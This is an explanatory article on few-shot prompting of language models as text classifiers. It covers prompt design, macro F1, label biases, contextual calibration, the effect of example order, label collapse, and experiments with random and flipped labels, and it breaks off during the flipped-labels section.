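# One-Shot and Few-Shot Prompting of Language Models, and Its Limits on Complex Classification

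## How examples in a prompt turn a language model into a classifier

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one class from a fixed list, such as an email to spam or not spam, a news article to a topic, or a customer's question to the department that can answer it. For years, the usual way to build a classifier was to collect thousands of labelled texts and train a model on them. Since about 2020, few-shot prompting has been an alternative. A user writes a few solved examples into the input of a general-purpose language model, puts the new text at the end, and takes the model's continuation as the answer, without changing the model itself.

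Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The initial text is the prompt. The model serves as a classifier when the most likely continuation of the prompt is the name of a class, though the procedure is not specific to classification.

### The parts of a prompt

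Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, sorted news articles into four topics. A prompt in the layout they used looks like this:

```
Put the article into one of these categories: World, Sports,
Business, Science/Technology. Answer with the category alone.

Article: The striker scored twice in the last ten minutes.
Category: Sports

Article: The central bank left interest rates unchanged.
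Category: Business

Article: Astronomers found water vapour on a distant planet.
Category:
```

The prompt opens with the instruction and the label set, which lists all the classes the model may choose from. Two examples follow, each an input with its correct label (papers also call an example a "demonstration", "exemplar" or "shot"). The new input comes last, in the same layout but without a label. Because both examples end in a single category name, the model is very likely to continue with a category name too.

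A base model, trained only to continue text, can take this prompt unchanged. Instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions, usually expect a conversation. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a system message states the task, the classes and the answer format. Each example becomes a user message containing a text, followed by an assistant message containing its class. The model then continues a conversation in which all the earlier answers were correct.

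Dwivedi and Soni also give the formal version. Let M be a model with frozen weights, Y the label set, and D_k a set of k examples (x_1, y_1) to (x_k, y_k). The prompt for a new input x is then a string:

```
p(x, D_k) = I + T(x_1, y_1) + ... + T(x_k, y_k) + Q(x)
```

Here the plus sign joins text, I is the instruction, T formats one example, and Q formats the new input. The model M turns the prompt into an output text s. A parser φ then maps s to the predicted label in Y, or to ⊥ if parsing fails. The classifier consists of the prompt, the model and the parser together, so changing the examples or the parser produces a different classifier even when M stays the same.

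The parser's mistakes affect the model's score, so the parser needs careful design. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, uses the example of the labels "Hate Speech" and "Not Hate Speech". A model may output the label alone, the label with a full stop, or a sentence giving reasons. A program that requires an exact match rejects most of these, while one that searches for "hate speech" anywhere in the output also matches "Not Hate Speech".

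Comparing the probabilities of candidate answers avoids the need to parse the model's output. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this for tasks with a fixed set of answers in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They computed the probability of each candidate answer as a continuation, usually per token so that longer answers were not at a disadvantage, and chose the highest. This method needs access to the probabilities, which some hosted models do not provide. It also does not remove label bias, a model's tendency to favour some labels whatever the input says. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from a set of test sentences and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of the items, compared with 52% when the sentences were intact. They corrected for this by subtracting each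 label's average score before choosing an answer. With this correction, the model kept 49% of its above-chance performance without the nouns, compared with only 22% by raw accuracy.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

The vocabulary comes from Brown and colleagues. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt includes as many examples as fit into the context window, the longest text the model can process at once. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. Windows are now much larger, and prompts with hundreds of examples or more are called many-shot.

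"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" treats one-shot prompting as a separate case because people often receive tasks that way. An online worker, for example, gets a description and one solved case. The paper also describes zero-shot prompting as sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person may need an example to understand the expected format.

Brown and colleagues called the underlying ability in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its prompt to do a task while its weights stay fixed. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading, because the examples may only point to a task that the training data already covered. Brown and colleagues left open whether models learn a new task from the examples or recognize one from training, and researchers have since investigated the question using examples with deliberately wrong labels.

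GPT-3's results made the method famous. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, the model averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task in its prompts, or 256 in total. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, averaged 69.0 after training on the benchmark's 125,000 examples. The best trained system was still well ahead of both at 89.0.

The same paper reported tasks on which the method failed. In WiC (Word-in-Context), the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 got 49.4% right, about the same as guessing (50%), and several rewordings of the prompt did not help. In natural language inference, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On ANLI, a version whose items people wrote to fool strong models, the smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than random guessing (33%). In the third and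 last round of the test, the full model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system at the time. Brown and colleagues noted that these tasks all involve comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that GPT-3 might do poorly on them because it processes text in only one direction.

Much of this is now out of date. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight newer language models without examples in the prompt, and the models scored 51% to 78% on ANLI. On RTE, an inference test with two classes, the same models scored 80% to 91%, compared with 69% for GPT-3 with 32 examples.

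Scores on WiC have improved less, at least for open models released between 2023 and early 2025. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built a new set of such items from a dictionary with fine distinctions of meaning, and six models scored between 56% and 75%. But many of the errors were debatable. One item uses *club* once for a social or sporting association and once for something closer to a decision-making body. The human label is "same meaning", but the model answered "different". The task doesn't specify how fine the distinction should be. Without written-out reasoning, listing the word's possible senses in the prompt raised the average score from 67.7% to 71.9%.

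### Examples, instructions and fine-tuning

Examples are one of three common ways to steer a model towards a task, and the other two are written instructions and fine-tuning.

An instruction changes only the prompt. It requires no labelled data, but someone must be able to put the rule into words, and those words add tokens to the prompt, from one line to several pages.

Examples, too, change only the prompt. They require correctly labelled cases rather than a definition, so they are useful for classes that people recognise easily but struggle to define. The prompt grows linearly with the number of examples, and the model has to process them all again for every new input. At 30 tokens each, one example for each of 150 classes adds up to 4,500 tokens, more than twice what GPT-3 could fit in its context window.

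Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. According to Brown and colleagues, it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled cases per task. It also requires a training run and usually leaves the user with a separate set of weights to maintain, but the prompt can stay short. A fine-tuned model may pick up accidental regularities of the training set and do worse on text from elsewhere. Researchers have compared the scores of fine-tuning and prompting most directly on customers' questions.

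A prompt can contain both instructions and examples, and they partly serve the same purpose. Schulhoff and colleagues cite a finding that, when a prompt included examples, a generic instruction such as "Complete the following task" gave better classification than one written for the task. Their survey also lists six choices involved in using examples: how many to include, what order to put them in, what mix of labels to use, how much care to take that the labels are correct, what format to use, and how similar the examples should be to the new input. The survey makes a recommendation on each but warns that any of these recommendations could worsen results on some tasks. Two people using the same model and data can therefore get different results if they make different choices.

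### What makes a classification task complex

Long label sets are difficult for prompted models. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods published in 24 papers with a prompted model, Jev. Jev reached a median of 87% of the original score on tasks with at most ten possible answers, and 61% on tasks with a hundred or more.

Unstated labeling conventions may be a bigger problem than length. Of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, the same study attributed 18 mainly to a convention that the annotators followed but the label's name does not state, and only 4 to large label sets. These counts are approximate because a language model drafted the diagnoses and an author checked them, with decent but imperfect agreement. In a dataset of implicit hate speech, for example, Jev took the label "Incitement to Violence" literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators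 had given it to 150. A prompt that contains only the label's name cannot convey such a convention, but examples might if they include the right cases.

Similar labels cause a related problem. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, studied classification schemes with many similar labels, where the distinctions are specific to a trade and models do not learn them in general training. A standard way to handle a long list of labels is to retrieve the few most similar to the input and have the model choose among them. Gupta and colleagues point out that this shortens the list but leaves the easily confused labels on it. They gained up to ten points over such retrieval by adding the labels a model tends to confuse, along with written rules for telling them apart.

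People disagree about how to apply some categories. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same written rules to 13 language models and three human coders. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and the models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the humans. Clearer rules raised agreement among models and humans alike. The pattern makes sense, although the only human coders were the paper's three authors, a small and unusual sample.

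*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, such as a slip or a misread instruction, from variation that reflects real ambiguity in the task. It notes that people disagree systematically even about natural language inference, which was once considered objective. When the reference label records only one of two defensible readings, a classifier can be marked wrong for giving the other. No choice of examples will bring it to 100% accuracy against such labels, and that should not be the goal.

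Some inputs fit no class. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) contains 22,500 queries covering 150 intents (things a user might want from an assistant) and another 1,200 that match none of them. A classifier restricted to the 150 labels misclassifies all 1,200. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) therefore add a label for out-of-scope inputs. Examples for this label are hard to choose because the inputs it covers may have nothing in common.

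Finally, classes differ in size, often by a lot, and this affects the measurement as much as the task.

### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. Suppose 80 of 100 items belong to class A, 15 to B and 5 to C. A program that answers A every time has an accuracy of 80% but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between the classes.

The usual remedy is macro F1, which is calculated from the recall and precision for each class. Recall is the share of the class's items that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of items given the class's label that belong to the class. The F1 score for each class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes, so C counts as much as A.

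For the program that always answers A, class A has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. B and C have a recall of zero. Their precision is zero divided by zero, which counts as zero under the convention in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019). The average of the three F1 scores, 0.89, 0 and 0, is about 0.30.

Suppose a second classifier correctly labels 64 of the A items, 12 of the B items and 4 of the C items. It mislabels the other 16 A items, 12 as B and 4 as C, and mislabels all the remaining B and C items as A.

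| | Always answers A | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for A (80 items) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 for B (15 items) | 0 | 0.62 |
| F1 for C (5 items) | 0 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro F1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

On CB, one of the inference tests in SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 75.6% on accuracy and 52.0 on F1, which the benchmark averages over the classes.

Opitz and Burst found two formulas in use under the name macro F1. Some papers average the per-class F1 scores, while others average precision and recall over the classes first and then combine the two averages. The choice hardly matters in the example above. Both formulas give 0.30 for the program that always answers A, and the other classifier gets 0.70 from the first formula and 0.72 from the second. But the two can differ by as much as 0.5, and the second favors heavily biased classifiers, so Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the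 per-class F1 scores. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that even this average does not treat classes quite equally, because the precision of one class depends on how many items the other classes have.

Small classes also make macro F1 unstable. If the second classifier mislabels one more of the five C items as A, accuracy falls by one point and macro F1 by four.

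## One example and its label: judging whether one sentence follows from another

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small instruction-tuned models on natural language inference, using macro F1 to compare prompts with zero to fifteen examples. For most of the models, the score with one example depended on that example's label. Phi-4-Mini stopped distinguishing the three classes of one dataset when its prompt contained one to five examples.

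### The task and the test

An item in natural language inference consists of a premise and a hypothesis. One premise in MNLI, the dataset with three classes, is "I knew him and liked and respected him." Its hypothesis is "I never knew the man", and the label is "Contradiction" because both cannot be true. If the hypothesis were "I respected him", the label would be "Entailment", because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "He was my teacher" would be "Neutral", because it could be true or false given the premise.

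QNLI and SciTail have two classes each. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. One item pairs a question about which land was ceded to Spain with a sentence about land that France gave to Great Britain, so the label is "Not Entailment". SciTail contains science statements labeled "Entails" or "Neutral". About 63% of its items are neutral, while the other two datasets are balanced.

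One MNLI pair in the pool of examples has the premise "The family.", the hypothesis "The couple." and the label "Neutral". If this is the only example in a prompt, it shows the model the layout and one possible answer, but hardly anything about inference.

The five models have between 3 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the researchers ran them at reduced numerical precision to save memory. They drew ten random sets of fifteen examples from each dataset and removed those 150 items from the evaluation data. Each model did the task with no examples, with a single example (trying each possible label in turn), with one example per class, and with larger numbers up to fifteen. Every score for a prompt with examples is an average over the ten sets. The short prompt asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis and requested a single word from the list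 of labels.

Dikaios and colleagues compared the probabilities of the labels instead of parsing the models' text. Brown and colleagues usually adjusted such comparisons for answer length, but Dikaios and colleagues did not, which put longer labels at some disadvantage. The label most likely to be affected is "Not Entailment", which has two words although the prompt specifies one word. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a distinct label bias and notes that recent correction methods mostly handle single-token labels.

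### Scores with and without examples

The table gives macro F1 without examples, then the best score with examples, and in brackets the number of examples that produced it.

| Model | MNLI | QNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.799 → 0.809 (15) | 0.887 → 0.896 (15) | 0.838 → 0.862 (10) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 → 0.686 (1) | 0.771 → 0.822 (1) | 0.782 → 0.865 (1) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.687 → 0.718 (10) | 0.840 → 0.841 (3) | 0.725 → 0.728 (2) |
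| Phi-4-Mini 3.8B | 0.508 → 0.806 (15) | 0.666 → 0.819 (10) | 0.412 → 0.745 (5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.395 → 0.454 (1) | 0.624 → 0.731 (8) | 0.322 → 0.566 (15) |

The benefit of examples depended mostly on the model. Gemma 2 did well without them and gained at most 2.4 points, while Phi-4-Mini gained between 15 and 33. These gains are somewhat inflated because each "best" score is the highest of eight settings, chosen on the same items used for the comparison with zero-shot prompting.

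Dikaios and colleagues conclude that adding examples beyond a small set generally brought no further gain. Their results support this only in part. In seven of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, the best prompt had ten or fifteen examples, although they note that much shorter prompts sometimes came close. Llama 3.1 is the clearest case for short prompts, since it did best with a single example on all three datasets and its QNLI scores fell as the prompt grew.

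They also found that their plain prompt beat more elaborate methods on MNLI. Mistral got 72.2% of the items right, compared with 63.4% in an earlier study that combined the results of several prompts and about 67% in one that posed the task as multiple choice. The multiple-choice study used the base model, so that comparison is loose. None of the five models came near older systems fine-tuned for the task. T5 reaches 92.2% and DeBERTa 91.1%, while Gemma 2 reached 80.9%.

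### The label of the single example

With one example in the prompt, an entailment example gave the best score in 11 of the 15 combinations. To check whether these wins could be luck, the researchers tested the differences across the ten sets of examples. Excluding Phi-4-Mini on MNLI, the advantage of entailment was statistically significant in six combinations. In several of these, the advantage held in all ten sets. For instance, Llama 3.1's effect size on QNLI is the largest the test can give with ten pairs, which suggests that it scored higher with the entailment example in every set. Only Mistral never scored best with an entailment example, and none of its differences were significant.

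The label also changed how often the models gave each answer. The researchers measured this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each class's predicted and true shares. It is 0 when the shares match and reaches 0.67 when a model gives every item in a balanced three-class dataset the same label.

On MNLI, Llama 3.2 had a distance of 0.26 without examples, 0.28 with an entailment example and 0.61 with a neutral one. Since the classes are equally common, a distance of 0.61 means that one class received about 94% of the answers. One example can also unbalance a model whose answers were almost perfectly balanced without it. On the same dataset, Gemma 2's distance rose from 0.01 without examples to 0.06 with an entailment example, 0.07 with a contradiction example and 0.12 with a neutral one.

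Dikaios and colleagues suspect that entailment examples help more because they carry more useful information, but they did not test this. Some models may also give the entailment label too rarely, and an example with that label may offset this bias. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a similar effect, in which two examples that both carried the negative label raised accuracy on an inference test from 70.2% to 73% by counteracting the model's bias. The distances fit this explanation for some models. On SciTail, Phi-4-Mini's distance fell from 0.36 to 0.18 with an entailment example, and both of Llama 3.1's significant cases show a similar drop. But Llama 3.2's F1 on MNLI rose with an entailment example even though its predicted shares got slightly worse, so offsetting a bias can't fully explain the improvement.

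### Phi-4-Mini's collapse

Without examples, Phi-4-Mini had a macro F1 of 0.508 on MNLI. With one example, it predicted the same class for every item. A classifier that does this on a balanced dataset with three classes has a macro F1 of 0.17.

The collapse lasted up to five examples. At eight, the score varied widely depending on which examples were used, and at fifteen the model scored 0.806, level with Gemma 2, which is more than twice its size. A user who tried only three and five examples would have wrongly concluded that examples make this model worse.

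An excess of one label among the examples cannot fully explain the collapse, because the prompts with three examples contained one of each class. The model did not collapse on QNLI. The failure came from the combination of this model with this dataset and its labels.

### Three label biases

Researchers noticed early on that a single example could make GPT-3 worse. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues traced the problem to three label biases. Their clearest figures come from a small, 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

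Majority label bias is the tendency to give the answer that appears most often among the examples. When a prompt has only one example, that example's label is the majority, so the model often repeats it. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 classes, accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. This bias may be stronger if the example resembles the new input. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a copying effect, in which models tend to repeat the label of an example whose text is very similar to the input.

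Recency bias is the tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The bias also appeared outside classification. When GPT-3 answered factual questions after four examples, it repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the last example's answer 16.1 points too often.

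Common token bias comes from the model's training data rather than the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was more likely to output words that are frequent in that data. In DBPedia, where all the classes are equally common, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and label names that are more frequent on the web generally got more predictions (a correlation of 0.67).

A biased model's probabilities may still separate the classes. Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability that GPT-3 assigned to "Positive" for film reviews, using one prompt. Most of the probabilities were too high, so the usual 50% cut-off produced many false positives. But positive reviews still tended to score higher than negative ones, and raising the cut-off to 68% classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

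Newer models also have such biases, though less regular ones. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models could recognise light verb constructions, phrases like "take a walk" in which the noun carries most of the meaning. With one example per class in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave the positive label too often and Qwen 2.5 the negative label, because the examples had shifted each model's decision threshold.

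*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The model's acceptance rate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher with one example labelled "Yes" than with one labelled "No". This figure is rough because only two examples of each label were tested, and the model that wrote the answers also saw the examples.

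Their test with four examples is cleaner because the answers being judged stayed the same. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers on one dataset. The model accepted 55% to 56% with two "Yes" and two "No" examples, and 86% when three of the four were "Yes". When three were "No", it still accepted 58%. Ahmad and colleagues think the model already leans towards "Yes", so negative examples have to overcome this bias before they show any effect. However, they tested only one set of examples for each uneven mix and didn't record the probabilities that would confirm this explanation.

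*Beyond Performance* (2024) found a weaker effect in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. For most tasks, an uneven mix of labels mattered little unless it was extreme, although the amount of label bias varied strongly with the choice of examples. This is somewhat reassuring for prompts with five or ten examples, but not for one-shot prompts, where the mix is always extreme because only one label appears.

### Contextual calibration

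Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no additional labelled data. It measures the bias by giving the model the same prompt with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A". In their example, a model prompted with one negative and one positive film review gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, whereas an unbiased model would give it 50%.

The reasoning behind the correction is simple. Suppose the probability of a label y for an input x is the product of a bias b(y), which depends on the model and the prompt, and the evidence e(x, y) in the input, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A content-free input provides the same evidence for every label, so its probabilities are proportional to the bias alone. Dividing by them removes the bias:

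```
p(y | x)    is proportional to  b(y) * e(x, y)
p(y | N/A)  is proportional to  b(y)

p(y | x) / p(y | N/A)  is proportional to  e(x, y)
```

The largest ratio gives the corrected answer. To get probabilities again, one divides each ratio by the sum of all of them. Here is an invented case with the three labels of MNLI:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
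| New sentence pair | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Ratio divided by the sum (4.21) | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Without the correction, the answer is "Entailment", which has a probability of 50% for the new pair. But the model gives that label 70% when the input contains no useful information. The new pair lowers that probability and doubles the probability of "Contradiction", so the corrected answer is "Contradiction". With two labels, the method is equivalent to moving the cut-off. In the film review example, a new review would need a probability above 61.8% to count as positive.

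On DBPedia, calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy with one example from 25.9% to 61.6%. The calibrated model reached 38.7% without examples, so it had learned a lot from the single example, but the bias had hidden this. The 2026 inference study by Dikaios and colleagues lacks this comparison. They computed the probability of every label but used the raw values, so their results can't separate what the model learns from an entailment example from how the example shifts the balance of its answers.

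Calibration can only bring out distinctions that the model already makes, and its benefits for inference were uneven. With four examples, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 45.2% to 60.7% on CB, which has three classes, but only from 58.7% to 60.4% on RTE, which has two. With one example on RTE, it made almost no difference (62.9% and 62.8%).

The choice of content-free input also matters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", an empty string and a token that stands for a hidden word, which raised accuracy on film reviews with one example from 66.5% to 79.0%. Using the word "the" instead raised it to only 69.1%, while a string of random letters did slightly better than averaging the three inputs. When the task uses pairs of sentences, putting "N/A" in both places makes the two sentences identical. A sentence entails itself, so this input may not be neutral between the labels.

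The method also needs access to label probabilities, and each measurement of the bias holds only for one prompt. With fixed examples, a program can measure the bias once and store it. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that when each input gets its own examples, the program has to measure the bias again for each one, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

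### The order of a few examples

Once a prompt has two examples, their order can affect accuracy. *Calibrate Before Use* reports that the small GPT-3 reached 88.5% accuracy when the prompt showed a negative review followed by a positive one. Reversing the two reviews lowered accuracy to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) systematically studied the effect of example order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. For most of their eleven classification datasets, they drew five random sets of four examples and ran all 24 possible orders of each set on four sizes of GPT-2 and the small GPT-3. To save money, they ran only 12 orders of two sets on the largest GPT-3.

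The same film reviews gave over 85% accuracy in some orders and about 50% in others. Accuracy varied less with a larger model on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the large one, but the large model's was still 7.3 points when it sorted sentences into subjective and objective, and 5.1 on CB. Adding examples improved average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the spread.

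Good orders did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders with the small and the large GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Fixed patterns of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, did not carry over either.

Most of the bad orders had something in common, which was that the model gave one label far too often. Contextual calibration improved accuracy but left a wide spread between orders. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to find good orders without labelled data. They had the model continue each prompt with new inputs of its own, threw away the labels it had generated, and classified the pooled inputs with each order in turn. For each order they calculated the entropy of the predicted labels:

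```
H = -(p_1 log p_1 + ... + p_m log p_m)
```

Here p_1 to p_m are the shares of inputs given each of the m labels. H is zero if all the inputs get the same label and highest if the labels are equally common. Using the four orders with the highest entropy raised accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the average order. The method favors orders that spread predictions evenly across the labels, which looks risky for datasets with very unequal classes. Still, it raised the large GPT-3's accuracy from 75.1% to 79.9% on CB, where the classes are not balanced.

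These models are now more than five years old, and order matters less in newer ones. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. They tried each of ten sets of examples in the same ten orders, using two examples per class in the classification tasks. Averaged over all models and tasks, the standard deviation was 2.0 points between orders of the same examples and 2.3 points between different sets in the same order. For most models, both figures were between 1 and 4 points.

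That is small next to the 10.7 points of the small GPT-3, but it still matters in comparisons. With ten orders, a standard deviation of two points typically puts about six points between the best and the worst. A researcher who tests two prompts in one order each could easily mistake the effect of order for an improvement in the prompt. Li and colleagues found a nearly optimal order by trying up to 128 orders on labelled development data, and about 250 items were enough. However, those items could also be put to other uses, including as examples. When Li and colleagues moved the best order from one mathematics dataset to another, it did no better than a random one.

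### Collapse in newer models

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found failures like Phi-4-Mini's in five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, generate text one token at a time. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in several hidden positions over repeated steps. The prompts had equal or nearly equal numbers of examples for two labels, so majority label bias could not explain the failures.

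The words chosen as labels had a large effect. Given eight example film reviews labelled alternately "positive" and "negative", Llama 3 answered "positive" for 91% of new reviews and Qwen3.5 for 88%, although only half of them were positive. Guo and Yuan then kept the same reviews but replaced the label words. With "strong" and "weak", Llama 3 answered "strong" 59% of the time and Qwen3.5 48%. With "kind" and "cruel", both models answered "kind" almost every time.

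The more frequent label word won in 7 of the 14 cases where the two words clearly differed in frequency, so common token bias predicted the winner no better than chance. The model's preference before it saw any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of the collapse in 33 of 45 cases. Recency bias was not dependable either. When the number of alternating examples changed from even to odd, some models moved away from the label at the end of the prompt, whereas *SMMILE* (2025) found the usual recency bias in models that answer medical questions about images. The order of the examples could also decide which label took over. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", Llama 3 nearly always answered "ancient" when the examples alternated and usually "modern" when they were grouped by label.

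Contextual calibration restored balance in only 16 of 45 collapsed cases with two labels and 49 of 894 with four. In the worst cases, the content-free input showed only part of the bias that appeared with real inputs, so the correction was too small. Batch calibration, which uses the average score of each label over a batch of real test inputs as its reference, restored balance in all 45 cases with two labels and 824 of the 894 with four. However, accuracy recovered in only 36 of the 45 two-label cases. The method also needs a batch of inputs before it can correct any of them, and if most of the batch really belongs to one class, it will correct for that imbalance as if it were bias.

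It is hard to say how often such collapses happen in ordinary use. Guo and Yuan's prompts contained only examples, with no instruction, and in an earlier version of the template a single space after the last colon changed the direction of the bias. But Phi-4-Mini collapsed even though its prompt included an instruction and a list of labels.

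## Experiments that change the labels in the examples

A solved example shows a language model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, what layout to follow, and which answer belongs to that input. Researchers test how much the pairing of input and answer matters by keeping the inputs and changing the labels.

The table shows three such changes for two film reviews, with the accuracy expected of two imaginary models. One model uses the examples only to recognise the task, then answers from what it learned in training. The other relies entirely on the pairs of text and label.

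| Labels | "A joy throughout" | "Dull and endless" | Only recognises the task | Only learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | high | high |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | high | about 50% |
| Flipped | negative | positive | high | near 0% |
| Unrelated | foo | bar | about 50% | high |

In the last row, "foo" counts as the correct answer for a positive review. Real models fall somewhere in between, depending on their size, the task and the number of examples.

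### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the random-label test on six models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They used 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of the 26. The prompts normally had 16 examples. Replacing all the labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

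Some models kept most of the benefit of the examples even when every label was wrong. MetaICL, a GPT-2 model further trained on prompts that contain examples, kept 92% of its gain in classification. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points but still did better than without examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. In three of four set-ups, replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model scored the labels directly. Showing the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, was no better than showing no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly convey the kind of input, the possible answers and the layout. They wrote that models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up the link between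 inputs and labels.

The test with random English words can't show whether a model could learn new label names, because each text got a random word and there was no consistent pairing to learn.

The averages also include three of the smaller models that, with direct scoring, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, so bad labels could not lower their scores there by much. On a dataset of financial news, bad labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

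### Labels matter more when a model can do the task

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets one by one. They varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters:

```
accuracy = b0 + b1 * (share of correct labels)
```

The slope b1 was about 0.31, which means that each additional percentage point of correct labels raised accuracy by about 0.31 points. In a balanced task with two classes, random labels are right half the time, so the line implies that accuracy is about 15 points lower with random labels than with correct ones. But the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest slope was on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Slopes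 below 0.1 occurred on tasks that the models could barely do.

Part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from the scoring method. Their main comparison used the "channel" method, in which the model computes how probable the text is given each label, rather than how probable each label is given the text. Yoo and colleagues found that this method, contextual calibration and a more detailed task description each make a model less sensitive to wrong labels.

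Wrong labels can also hurt performance even if the model learns nothing from the pairs. If most items in a dataset belong to one class, changing labels at random makes that class less common among the examples, and majority label bias then shifts the answers. Yoo and colleagues tested for this effect with balanced examples for the unbalanced datasets. The average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

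*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured probabilities as well as accuracy. It tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of examples that fit into the context window. With the largest model, Llama 2 70B, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the correct label on all nine tasks. On film reviews it fell by 0.51, a 40% drop in the geometric mean probability. This drop may not show up in accuracy, because a label can lose a lot of probability and still be the most likely answer.

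The losses grew with the number of examples and were greater in larger models. This helps explain why they were small in the original study, which mostly used 16 examples and included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

Kossen and colleagues also tested models on a task that could not have been in any model's training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and had the models identify who wrote each one. All the Llama 2 models beat random guessing, and larger ones did better. Training may have taught a model what authorship identification is, but not how these two people write, so it had to learn that from the labelled messages. The small losses reported by Min and colleagues may well be right for their set-up, but the claim that models don't learn the link between inputs and labels is too broad.

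### Flipped and unrelated labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, follow a consistent rule, but that rule contradicts what the words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models from OpenAI and Google with both flipped and unrelated labels, using 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped rule would score close to 0%.

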